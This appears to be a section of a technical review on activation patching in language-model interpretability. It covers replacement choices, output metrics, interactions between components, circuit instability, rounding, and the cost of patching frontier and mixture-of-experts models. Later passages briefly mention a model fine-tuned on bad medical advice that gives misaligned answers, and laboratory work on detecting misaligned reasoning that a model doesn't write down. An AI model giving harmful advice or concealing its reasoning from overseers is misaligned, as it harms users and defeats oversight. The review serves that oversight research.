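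## What exact interventions leave uncertain

The methods described so far treat the result of activation patching as correct, and their error bounds describe how close an estimate is to it. But a researcher can have a narrow interval around a patching effect and still misjudge the component. In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9 copies the right name to the output in the indirect-object task. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched this head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Putting its contrasting activation into the clean run lowered the logit difference by 0.294 on average. Putting its clean activation into the contrasting run raised the logit difference by 2.575. Both measurements are exact, but the second effect is almost nine times as large as the first.

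### The replacement value

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on a contrasting prompt. Researchers also replace activations with zeros, with their average over many prompts, or with their value on a randomly chosen prompt (resampling). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) compares these choices for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, measuring how far each replacement moves the model's predictions from the original ones. It also adds a new replacement, the constant that does the least damage on average, found by gradient descent.

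The table gives the median component's effect as a multiple of its effect under this optimal constant. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from contrasting prompts.

| Replacement | Effect relative to optimal constant | Rank correlation with contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Resampled | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Average | 3.0 | 0.83 |
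| Contrasting prompt | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.91 |

A replacement can cause damage by deleting information that later layers need. It can also give those layers misleading input, such as a different name or a value that the network never normally produces. Li and Janson call this spoofing. No replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant, so they attribute any damage beyond that to spoofing. By that measure, spoofing accounts for 89% of the median component's effect when the replacement value is zero.

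Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant shows how well the model could perform without the component's information, but this doesn't suit every question. A researcher who wants to know which components carry information about the one name that differs between two prompts still needs a contrasting prompt.

The choice of replacement can even change the sign of an effect. When Erramilli replaced the outputs of GPT-2's three main name-copying heads with their averages, the logit difference fell by 0.304. Going by the published figures, replacing them with zeros raised it by about 0.12. Both changes are small, so the reversal may not be reliable, but a researcher who tried only one replacement would have no reason to doubt the sign.

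Results also depend on how researchers construct the contrasting prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. For factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that don't occur in normal use. On clean indirect-object prompts, the name-copying heads give 58% of their attention to the correct name. Noise splits their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%, while a swap shifts it to the other name.

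### The output score

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends scores that are roughly linear in the logits, because most effects add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold. If the model has only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 raises the right answer's probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 4 raises the probability only from 95% to 98%. The same increase in logit difference therefore looks almost eight times as large in the first case when measured in probability.

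Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of output metric can change where a computation appears to happen. They patched MLP outputs at different words of factual prompts. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when they scored the output by probability, and 1.22 times when they used the logit difference. Someone who looked only at probabilities would conclude that the model processes facts mainly at the subject's last token.

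Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2. In the contrasting run, the right name had a probability of only 3%, so restoring this head could lower it by at most three percentage points. The probability fell by 2.2 points, which was too little to pass the detection threshold. The same intervention detected the head when the effect was measured by logit difference.

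Researchers who study whole circuits must also choose how to average. Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit by replacing everything outside it, and reported that 87% of the logit difference remained. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that equally reasonable versions of the test could give scores above 100% or below 0%. For example, replacing connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores.

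The result even depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after calculating the circuit's percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the full model, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

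### Components that depend on each other

Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name, and the later layers need only one copy. Let $a$ be 1 if head A has its clean activation and 0 if it has a contrasting one, define $b$ the same way for head B, and let the score be $3\max(a,b)$. Starting from the clean run, replacing only one head's activation with the contrasting one doesn't change the score, because the other head still supplies the name. Replacing both lowers the score by 3. The table compares this case with one in which the later layers need both heads.

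| Score | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 0 | −3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| $3ab$ | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

In the first row, removing each head separately would give an effect of exactly zero, even over a million prompts. Restoring activations in the contrasting run shows an effect for both heads in the first row but for neither in the second. Removal tests whether an activation is necessary while everything else works, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient by itself.

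GPT-2 has backup heads that behave partly like those in the first row. On one prompt template, Erramilli found that removing the three main name-copying heads lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing eight backup heads lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the 0.813 obtained by adding the separate effects, so the backups matter much more once the main heads are gone. Including this interaction in a model only slightly improved its predictions of the effect of removing mixed subsets of heads, reducing the average error from 0.386 to 0.377. An interaction can therefore be large when whole groups are removed but matter little for most of the interventions a researcher tests.

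**The interaction inside a single effect.** Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that even patching one component includes an interaction with the rest of the network. Let $Y_{11}$ be the score when the rest of the network and the component are both clean. The first subscript describes the rest of the network, the second describes the component, and 0 means contrasting. Then

$$\underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{10}}_{\text{loss from removal}} = \underbrace{Y_{01}-Y_{00}}_{\text{gain from restoration}} + \underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

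For head 9 in layer 9, this is 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. The head ranks first of 144 by restoration and twelfth by removal.

The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly. Otherwise, its maximum size grows with how much the change of prompt alters the component and everything else. Removal and restoration therefore rank components similarly when the two prompts are similar. For subject-verb agreement, where the contrasting prompt changes one word between singular and plural, the rank correlation between removal and restoration in GPT-2 small was 0.996. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.92 when the contrasting prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

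Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the restoration effect "pure" because it excludes the interaction, but ranking by it creates different errors. Some heads help by detecting the repeated name. A contrasting prompt with three unrelated names has no repetition to detect, so restoring one of these heads does almost nothing, even though the circuit needs it. A researcher who measures both directions can identify both kinds of error.

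Interactions between groups can even reverse the direction of a group's effect. Patching the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but they shift the output towards the wrong name once the circuit is patched.

Testing every pair of components is rarely practical, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and a layer of 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs. Erramilli tried changing many components at once and fitting a model with a term for every component and every pair. In a simulation with 64 components and 2,016 pairs, where only two components and two pairs had any effect, 64 to 72 measurements were enough to find the pairs and accurately predict the effects of new interventions. Methods without pair terms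 explained less than half the variance, however well they measured the single effects.

The saving depends on most pairs having no interaction, which may not be true in a real network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 36 pairs of heads, each made up of a head that helps detect the repeated name and a head that uses this information, and all 36 interacted. They chose groups they expected to interact, so the result doesn't show how common interactions are across the whole model. But a method that assumes that only a handful of pairs interact could fail on this circuit.

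### Circuits that change with data and settings

Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits from resampled data. The overlap was higher with newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80). Resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data, so 0.56 may overstate the instability researchers would see with fresh prompts.

The circuits varied more when the settings changed. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues varied the gradient method, the replacement value and the way of combining prompts, then compared each resulting circuit with the most typical one. The lowest overlaps were 0.071 on the indirect-object task and 0.086 on the greater-than task.

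The first of these figures comes from circuits of nine and six connections that share only one. Both gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts. There is little reason to expect such inaccurate circuits to overlap, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. On the greater-than task, circuits of 10 and 28 connections shared only three, yet each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts. These data don't favour either circuit, so measuring effects more precisely might not settle which one describes the mechanism.

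*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits found with integrated gradients and relevance patching across six tasks and five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits found with integrated gradients for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

More exact measurements would probably reduce the disagreement between the two methods, since both only approximate the effects. But they would not solve another problem in the paper's results. When integrated gradients selected the components, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. These accuracy losses come from real interventions, and they show that the selected components matter, but not that they do anything specific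 to the task.

### Rounding in the reference values

Repeating an exact run usually gives the same number, but that number can still contain a rounding error. A logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125 in the 16-bit format BF16, and in steps of about 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic. Even the 32-bit steps can matter when a researcher compares methods by their errors on thousands of tiny effects.

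The advantage of Zhang and colleagues' shared shift over verification alone shrank when measured against 64-bit logits. The largest proportional drop was for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-14B, where the advantage fell from 10.9% to 4.1% (95% interval 0.5% to 8.1%).

The method still performed better, but the size of its advantage depended on which reference values were treated as exact. Researchers should recompute a sample of small effects and small differences between methods in higher precision before interpreting them.

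### From the measured effect to the mechanism

Engineers separate two kinds of error in a simulation. Results from a coarse grid may differ from those from a fine grid, and the fine-grid results may differ from measurements of a real wing, perhaps because the equations describe turbulence badly. Multi-fidelity methods can reduce the first error, but the second can be found only by comparing the simulation with those measurements.

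In patching, the first error is the residual, which an exact run eliminates. The second is the gap between the patching effect and the researcher's account of how the network works. The comparison is imperfect because patching runs the real network and leaves nothing out. The uncertainty comes from interpreting the response, and researchers have no equivalent of a wind tunnel to show them the mechanism directly.

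The closest substitute for ground truth is a transformer compiled from a known program with a tool called Tracr, but even then the correct circuit depends on the intervention. Miller and colleagues studied a program that calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing its activation with zeros destroys that information and makes the connection look essential, while replacing it with a value from another prompt changes nothing and makes it look irrelevant. Both results are correct, and the researcher has to decide whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

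Whether an effect is additive or an interaction also depends on the choice of components. Erramilli examined compiled programs that detect the letter A followed by B. The finished detector has an additive effect if it is one of the components, but if the components include only the separate signals for the two letters, the same computation is an interaction between those signals. Compiled programs may be too simple to test methods properly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between single components and the rest of the network in 99 of 129 such programs.

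Successfully controlling a model doesn't establish the mechanism either. Erramilli trained a small transformer to track two independent hidden states, then tried to control one of them with a signal and an intervention that deliberately mixed the two states. The error in the target state fell from 25.0 to 4.8, close to the 3.6 achieved with the correct signal and direction, but movement in the other state roughly doubled.

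A researcher can avoid much of this trouble by claiming no more than the intervention tested. The claim "Head 9 in layer 9 finds the indirect object" is hard to test. It is much easier to test whether replacing the head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names lowers the logit difference by about 0.29 on average, because anyone with the model can draw new prompts from the same generator and check. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the procedure precisely, including the replacement, the direction, the token positions and the score.

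Such a claim is narrow, but it is enough for someone who plans to make that particular change to the model. A broader claim requires showing that the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the intervention and reporting how much the circuit changes.

Some of these comparisons take very little compute with attribution patching. The gradient from the clean run is the same for every fixed replacement value, so testing a new value only requires multiplying that gradient by a different change in activation. Changing the score or reversing the patching direction requires another backward pass. Each version still needs its own exact measurements on random prompts, because a correction fitted to one replacement or score may be wrong for another.

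## Costs and obstacles in frontier models

Qwen3-32B appears to be the largest model in which anyone has combined gradient estimates with exact patching. In that model, Zhang and colleagues patched about 1% of the neurons in each layer they tested. Frontier models are far larger. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) traces the growth of open-weight models from Mixtral's 47 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion and Kimi K3's trillions.

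### What researchers have tested

Most of the evidence comes from even smaller models. Zhang and Wang tested their curvature corrections on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The largest model Kramár and colleagues tested was Pythia-12B. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared derivative-based estimates with exact interventions in two newer models of 35 and 26 billion parameters, but used the exact results only to score the estimates, not to correct them.

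The leading laboratories have published little about how well gradient estimates work in their own models. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI applied attribution to learned features to find causes of bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary note on using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which features will steer a model. No laboratory appears to have published a systematic comparison of gradient estimates with exact effects in its largest models, so outsiders don't know how large the residuals are.

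The interpretability company Goodfire has shown that some of the necessary infrastructure works on a trillion-parameter model. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers recorded one layer's activations in Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, trained a sparse autoencoder on them, and steered the model by turning features up or down during reasoning. Steering and patching both require overwriting activations during a run. Goodfire's work did not require a backward pass through the model.

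### A budget for 10,000 components

Suppose a researcher wants the average effects of 10,000 components over 1,000 prompts. The table shows one reasonable plan, with compute in forward passes.

| Measurement | Components | Prompts | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Exact runs on the largest estimates | 100 | 200, chosen at random | 20,000 |
| Exact runs on random other components | 300 | 200, chosen at random | 60,000 |
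| Total | | | 84,000 |
| Exhaustive patching, for comparison | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million |

The plan uses 0.84% of the compute of exhaustive patching and measures the shortlisted components well. If a component's effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 with the gradient estimates, the standard error of its average effect is 0.021, compared with 0.035 from the exact runs alone.

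The main weakness is that large effects could be missed among the other 9,900 components. Even if the 300 random ones show none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 100 large effects among the rest.

Using the same 60,000 runs to measure 3,000 random components on 20 prompts each would lower the bound to about 10 missed components. Each average would have a standard error of about 0.11, small enough to notice an effect of 1 and follow it up. The main drawback is that 20 prompts can easily miss a component that matters only occasionally.

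The time this would take in a trillion-parameter model can be roughly estimated from Goodfire's figures. Its system processed 14,000 tokens per second on eight graphics processors (GPUs) while recording activations. If patched runs were as fast and prompts were 100 tokens long, the 80,000 exact runs would take about 10 minutes and exhaustive patching would take 20 hours, so a laboratory could patch everything. With transcripts of 10,000 tokens, at the same speed, the plan would take 16 hours and exhaustive patching would take 83 days, so the savings matter much more.

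### Memory for gradients

A forward pass alone can discard each layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but computing gradients requires storing them for the backward pass. Goodfire's recordings take about 11 kilobytes per token for one layer, after compression. At that rate, storing the residual stream of a 60-layer model for a 10,000-token transcript would take 6.6 gigabytes. A backward pass also needs values from inside the attention heads and MLP blocks. All of this has to fit in memory alongside the model's weights, which already take up eight GPUs for Kimi K2 Thinking.

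Training software deals with this by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass, so the gradients in the budget above would take 5,000 forward-pass equivalents instead of 4,000. Engineering is the harder problem, because Goodfire got its speed from an inference server, which runs forward passes for many users at once. Computing gradients would take separate software, closer to what laboratories use for training.

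Memory therefore limits only the gradient estimates. Exact patching and the random-subset runs of Kramár and colleagues need no gradients, so both still work on an inference server modified to overwrite activations. Second-order corrections need more memory than ordinary gradients because the computer must also keep a record of the backward pass to differentiate through it.

### Routing between experts

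Many of the largest models use mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and runs only the highest-scoring few. Deng reports that the number of experts per layer has grown from a handful to nearly 900.

Routing breaks an assumption behind every derivative-based estimate. Patching a component can change the router's scores in a later layer, and if one expert overtakes another, the output can jump. If the jumps occur at points $s_1, s_2, \dots$ along the path from the clean activation to the contrasting one, then

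$$f(1)-f(0)=\int_0^1 f'(s)\,ds+\sum_j\left[f(s_j^+)-f(s_j^-)\right],$$

where the terms in brackets are the sizes of the jumps. Gradients recover only the integral. Suppose the score falls steadily by 0.1 over the whole path and drops by another 1 when an expert changes halfway. The true effect is −1.1, but the estimate is −0.1 whether the researcher uses one gradient or a thousand.

Xu and colleagues measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which run eight experts per layer. At the last token of multiple-choice questions, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in two or three chosen layers and recorded the change in logit difference between the reference answer and a competing token. They then repeated each intervention while forcing the other layers to keep their original experts. The table gives averages over 24 questions, in logits.

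| Quantity | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the exact effect, normal routing | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Error of the five-step curvature correction, normal routing | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Size of the exact effect, later experts fixed | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Error of the five-step curvature correction, later experts fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| Difference between the two exact effects | 0.058 | 0.123 |

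With the later experts fixed, the derivative-based estimates were almost perfect. With normal routing, the error was about half the size of the effect on Qwen3.6 and almost a third on Gemma4. Increasing the number of steps from five to twenty barely changed the error. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in a mixture-of-experts model, where attributions from integrated gradients did not add up to the full change in output, and traces it to the choice of experts.

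Fixing the experts changes the quantity being estimated. It gives an accurate estimate of the effect in a model that can't switch experts. The last row of the table shows that this effect differs from the effect with normal routing by about as much as the original derivative-based estimates did.

These interventions are probably a severe test, because swapping an expert itself changes the routing. Patching one attention head may disturb later routers less, but nobody appears to have published the equivalent comparison for heads.

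Xu and colleagues also built a correction that follows the routers' scores from layer to layer and uses the recorded outputs of experts that the model did not run. It reduced the error of the five-step correction by 60% to 63% on Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% on Gemma4, depending on the set of questions. However, computing it took longer than running the interventions, so it does not yet save time.

Exact patching works normally in these models. Routing makes the gradient estimate less accurate, and it probably also lowers the correlation across prompts, since a patch may cause a switch on one prompt and none on the next. The clean run records how close each router came to choosing a different expert, which shows where a switch is likely. Researchers could give prompts with near ties a higher chance of exact measurement, then weight the results to keep the average unbiased. *RouterInterp* (2026)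 studies the switch directly by approximating how removing a learned feature would change whether the router selects a given expert.

### Millions of learned features

The budget above assumed 10,000 components, but a dictionary of learned features can be much larger. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the sparse autoencoder for a single middle layer of GPT-4o's base model has 2 million features.

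The large number of features in frontier models mainly limits the exact measurements. One backward pass still estimates every feature's effect, but exact tests on a small random sample give an almost useless bound on how many large effects were missed. If 300 random features show no large effect, up to 20,000 others could still have one. Lowering that bound to 100 would require testing 60,000 random features, or 12 million runs at 200 prompts per feature.

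Sparsity reduces the number of features that need patching. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and a feature that is inactive on both the clean and the contrasting prompt has an effect of exactly zero. But a feature that is active on one prompt in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of 200 prompts. One solution is to sample only from the prompts where the feature's activation changes, then multiply the average effect by the share of such prompts. The estimate is still unbiased because the effect is known to be zero on all other prompts.

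Less is known about the correlation between gradients and exact effects for features. It was very high in two layers of GPT-2, but Zhang and Wang leave the extra curvature from the autoencoder to future work, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their method on sparse features.

Some researchers now argue that learned features are unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and reports similar results for Kimi K3. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also describe neurons as sparse and predictable.

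Using neurons would avoid training a dictionary, but it wouldn't reduce the number of components much. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons in each of its 64 layers, or about 1.6 million in total. The number of neurons that matter for each token also seems to grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

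*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If a fact is spread across many neurons, patching them one at a time could show only small effects, even if the measurements are accurate.

### Long sampled outputs

The methods described so far assume a score that the researcher can calculate from the logits at one position. Many behaviours of interest, such as giving harmful advice, appear only in a long answer that the model generates by sampling tokens.

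In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used exact interventions to find out where a fine-tuned model's behaviour came from. They copied its stored attention keys and values into the original model, and vice versa. To measure the effect, they sampled 20 answers per prompt, so each reported rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model gave none. Copying all the keys and values into the original model raised its rate to 4.8%.

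Sampling makes the exact measurement noisy, so it has to be repeated. If a behaviour appears in 5% of answers, measuring its rate with a standard error of half a percentage point requires 1,900 independent answers. Doing this for each of the 100 shortlisted components in the budget requires 190,000 answers. Each answer takes many forward passes because the model generates one token at a time.

The noise also limits how closely any low-compute estimate can correlate with the measured effects. With 20 answers per prompt and a 5% rate, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. If a component's true effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect predictor of that effect would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured effects.

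The gradient has a different problem because the choice of a token is not differentiable. A common workaround is to fix an answer in advance and score the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. Loos and Eberle used fixed answers when they extended the patch one token at a time, comparing the patched model's predictions with those of the original and fine-tuned models. They warn that this measure may not match how the model would behave. A researcher could still use such a score as a control variate for the behaviour rate if a pilot shows that the two are correlated.

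### Access to the weights

Researchers outside a laboratory usually reach its best models through an interface that returns text. They can't read or overwrite activations, so they can't compute gradient estimates or run exact interventions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) remarks that outsiders have no idea whether the techniques in the recent work on neurons apply to models with non-public architectures.

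Results from open-weight models can only partly substitute for measurements on closed frontier models, because the correlation between gradient estimates and exact effects can change from one architecture to another. A laboratory could help without releasing its weights by running patches on request and returning the logits. Outside researchers could then make exact measurements on a random sample, but they still couldn't compute gradients.

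### How much demand there is for complete accounts

Laboratories have the access that outsiders lack, but some are moving away from explaining every component. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its main concerns are detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

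This is evidence that demand for complete tables of average effects has weakened at two laboratories at least, but it is weaker evidence about demand for patching in general. Lindsey cites urgent safety needs as a reason for the change, and work on neurons at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme shows that interest in individual components continues.

Researchers investigating an incident also need a different target. They usually want to know why a model took one particular action, so they need to measure effects on a single transcript. If the action began with an identifiable token, such as the first word of a forbidden command, they can keep the transcript up to that point and measure the token's logit. Patching 100 candidates in a 10,000-token transcript would then take just over a minute at Goodfire's speed. That is easily fast enough for exact measurement, and the gradients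 are useful mainly for choosing the candidates.
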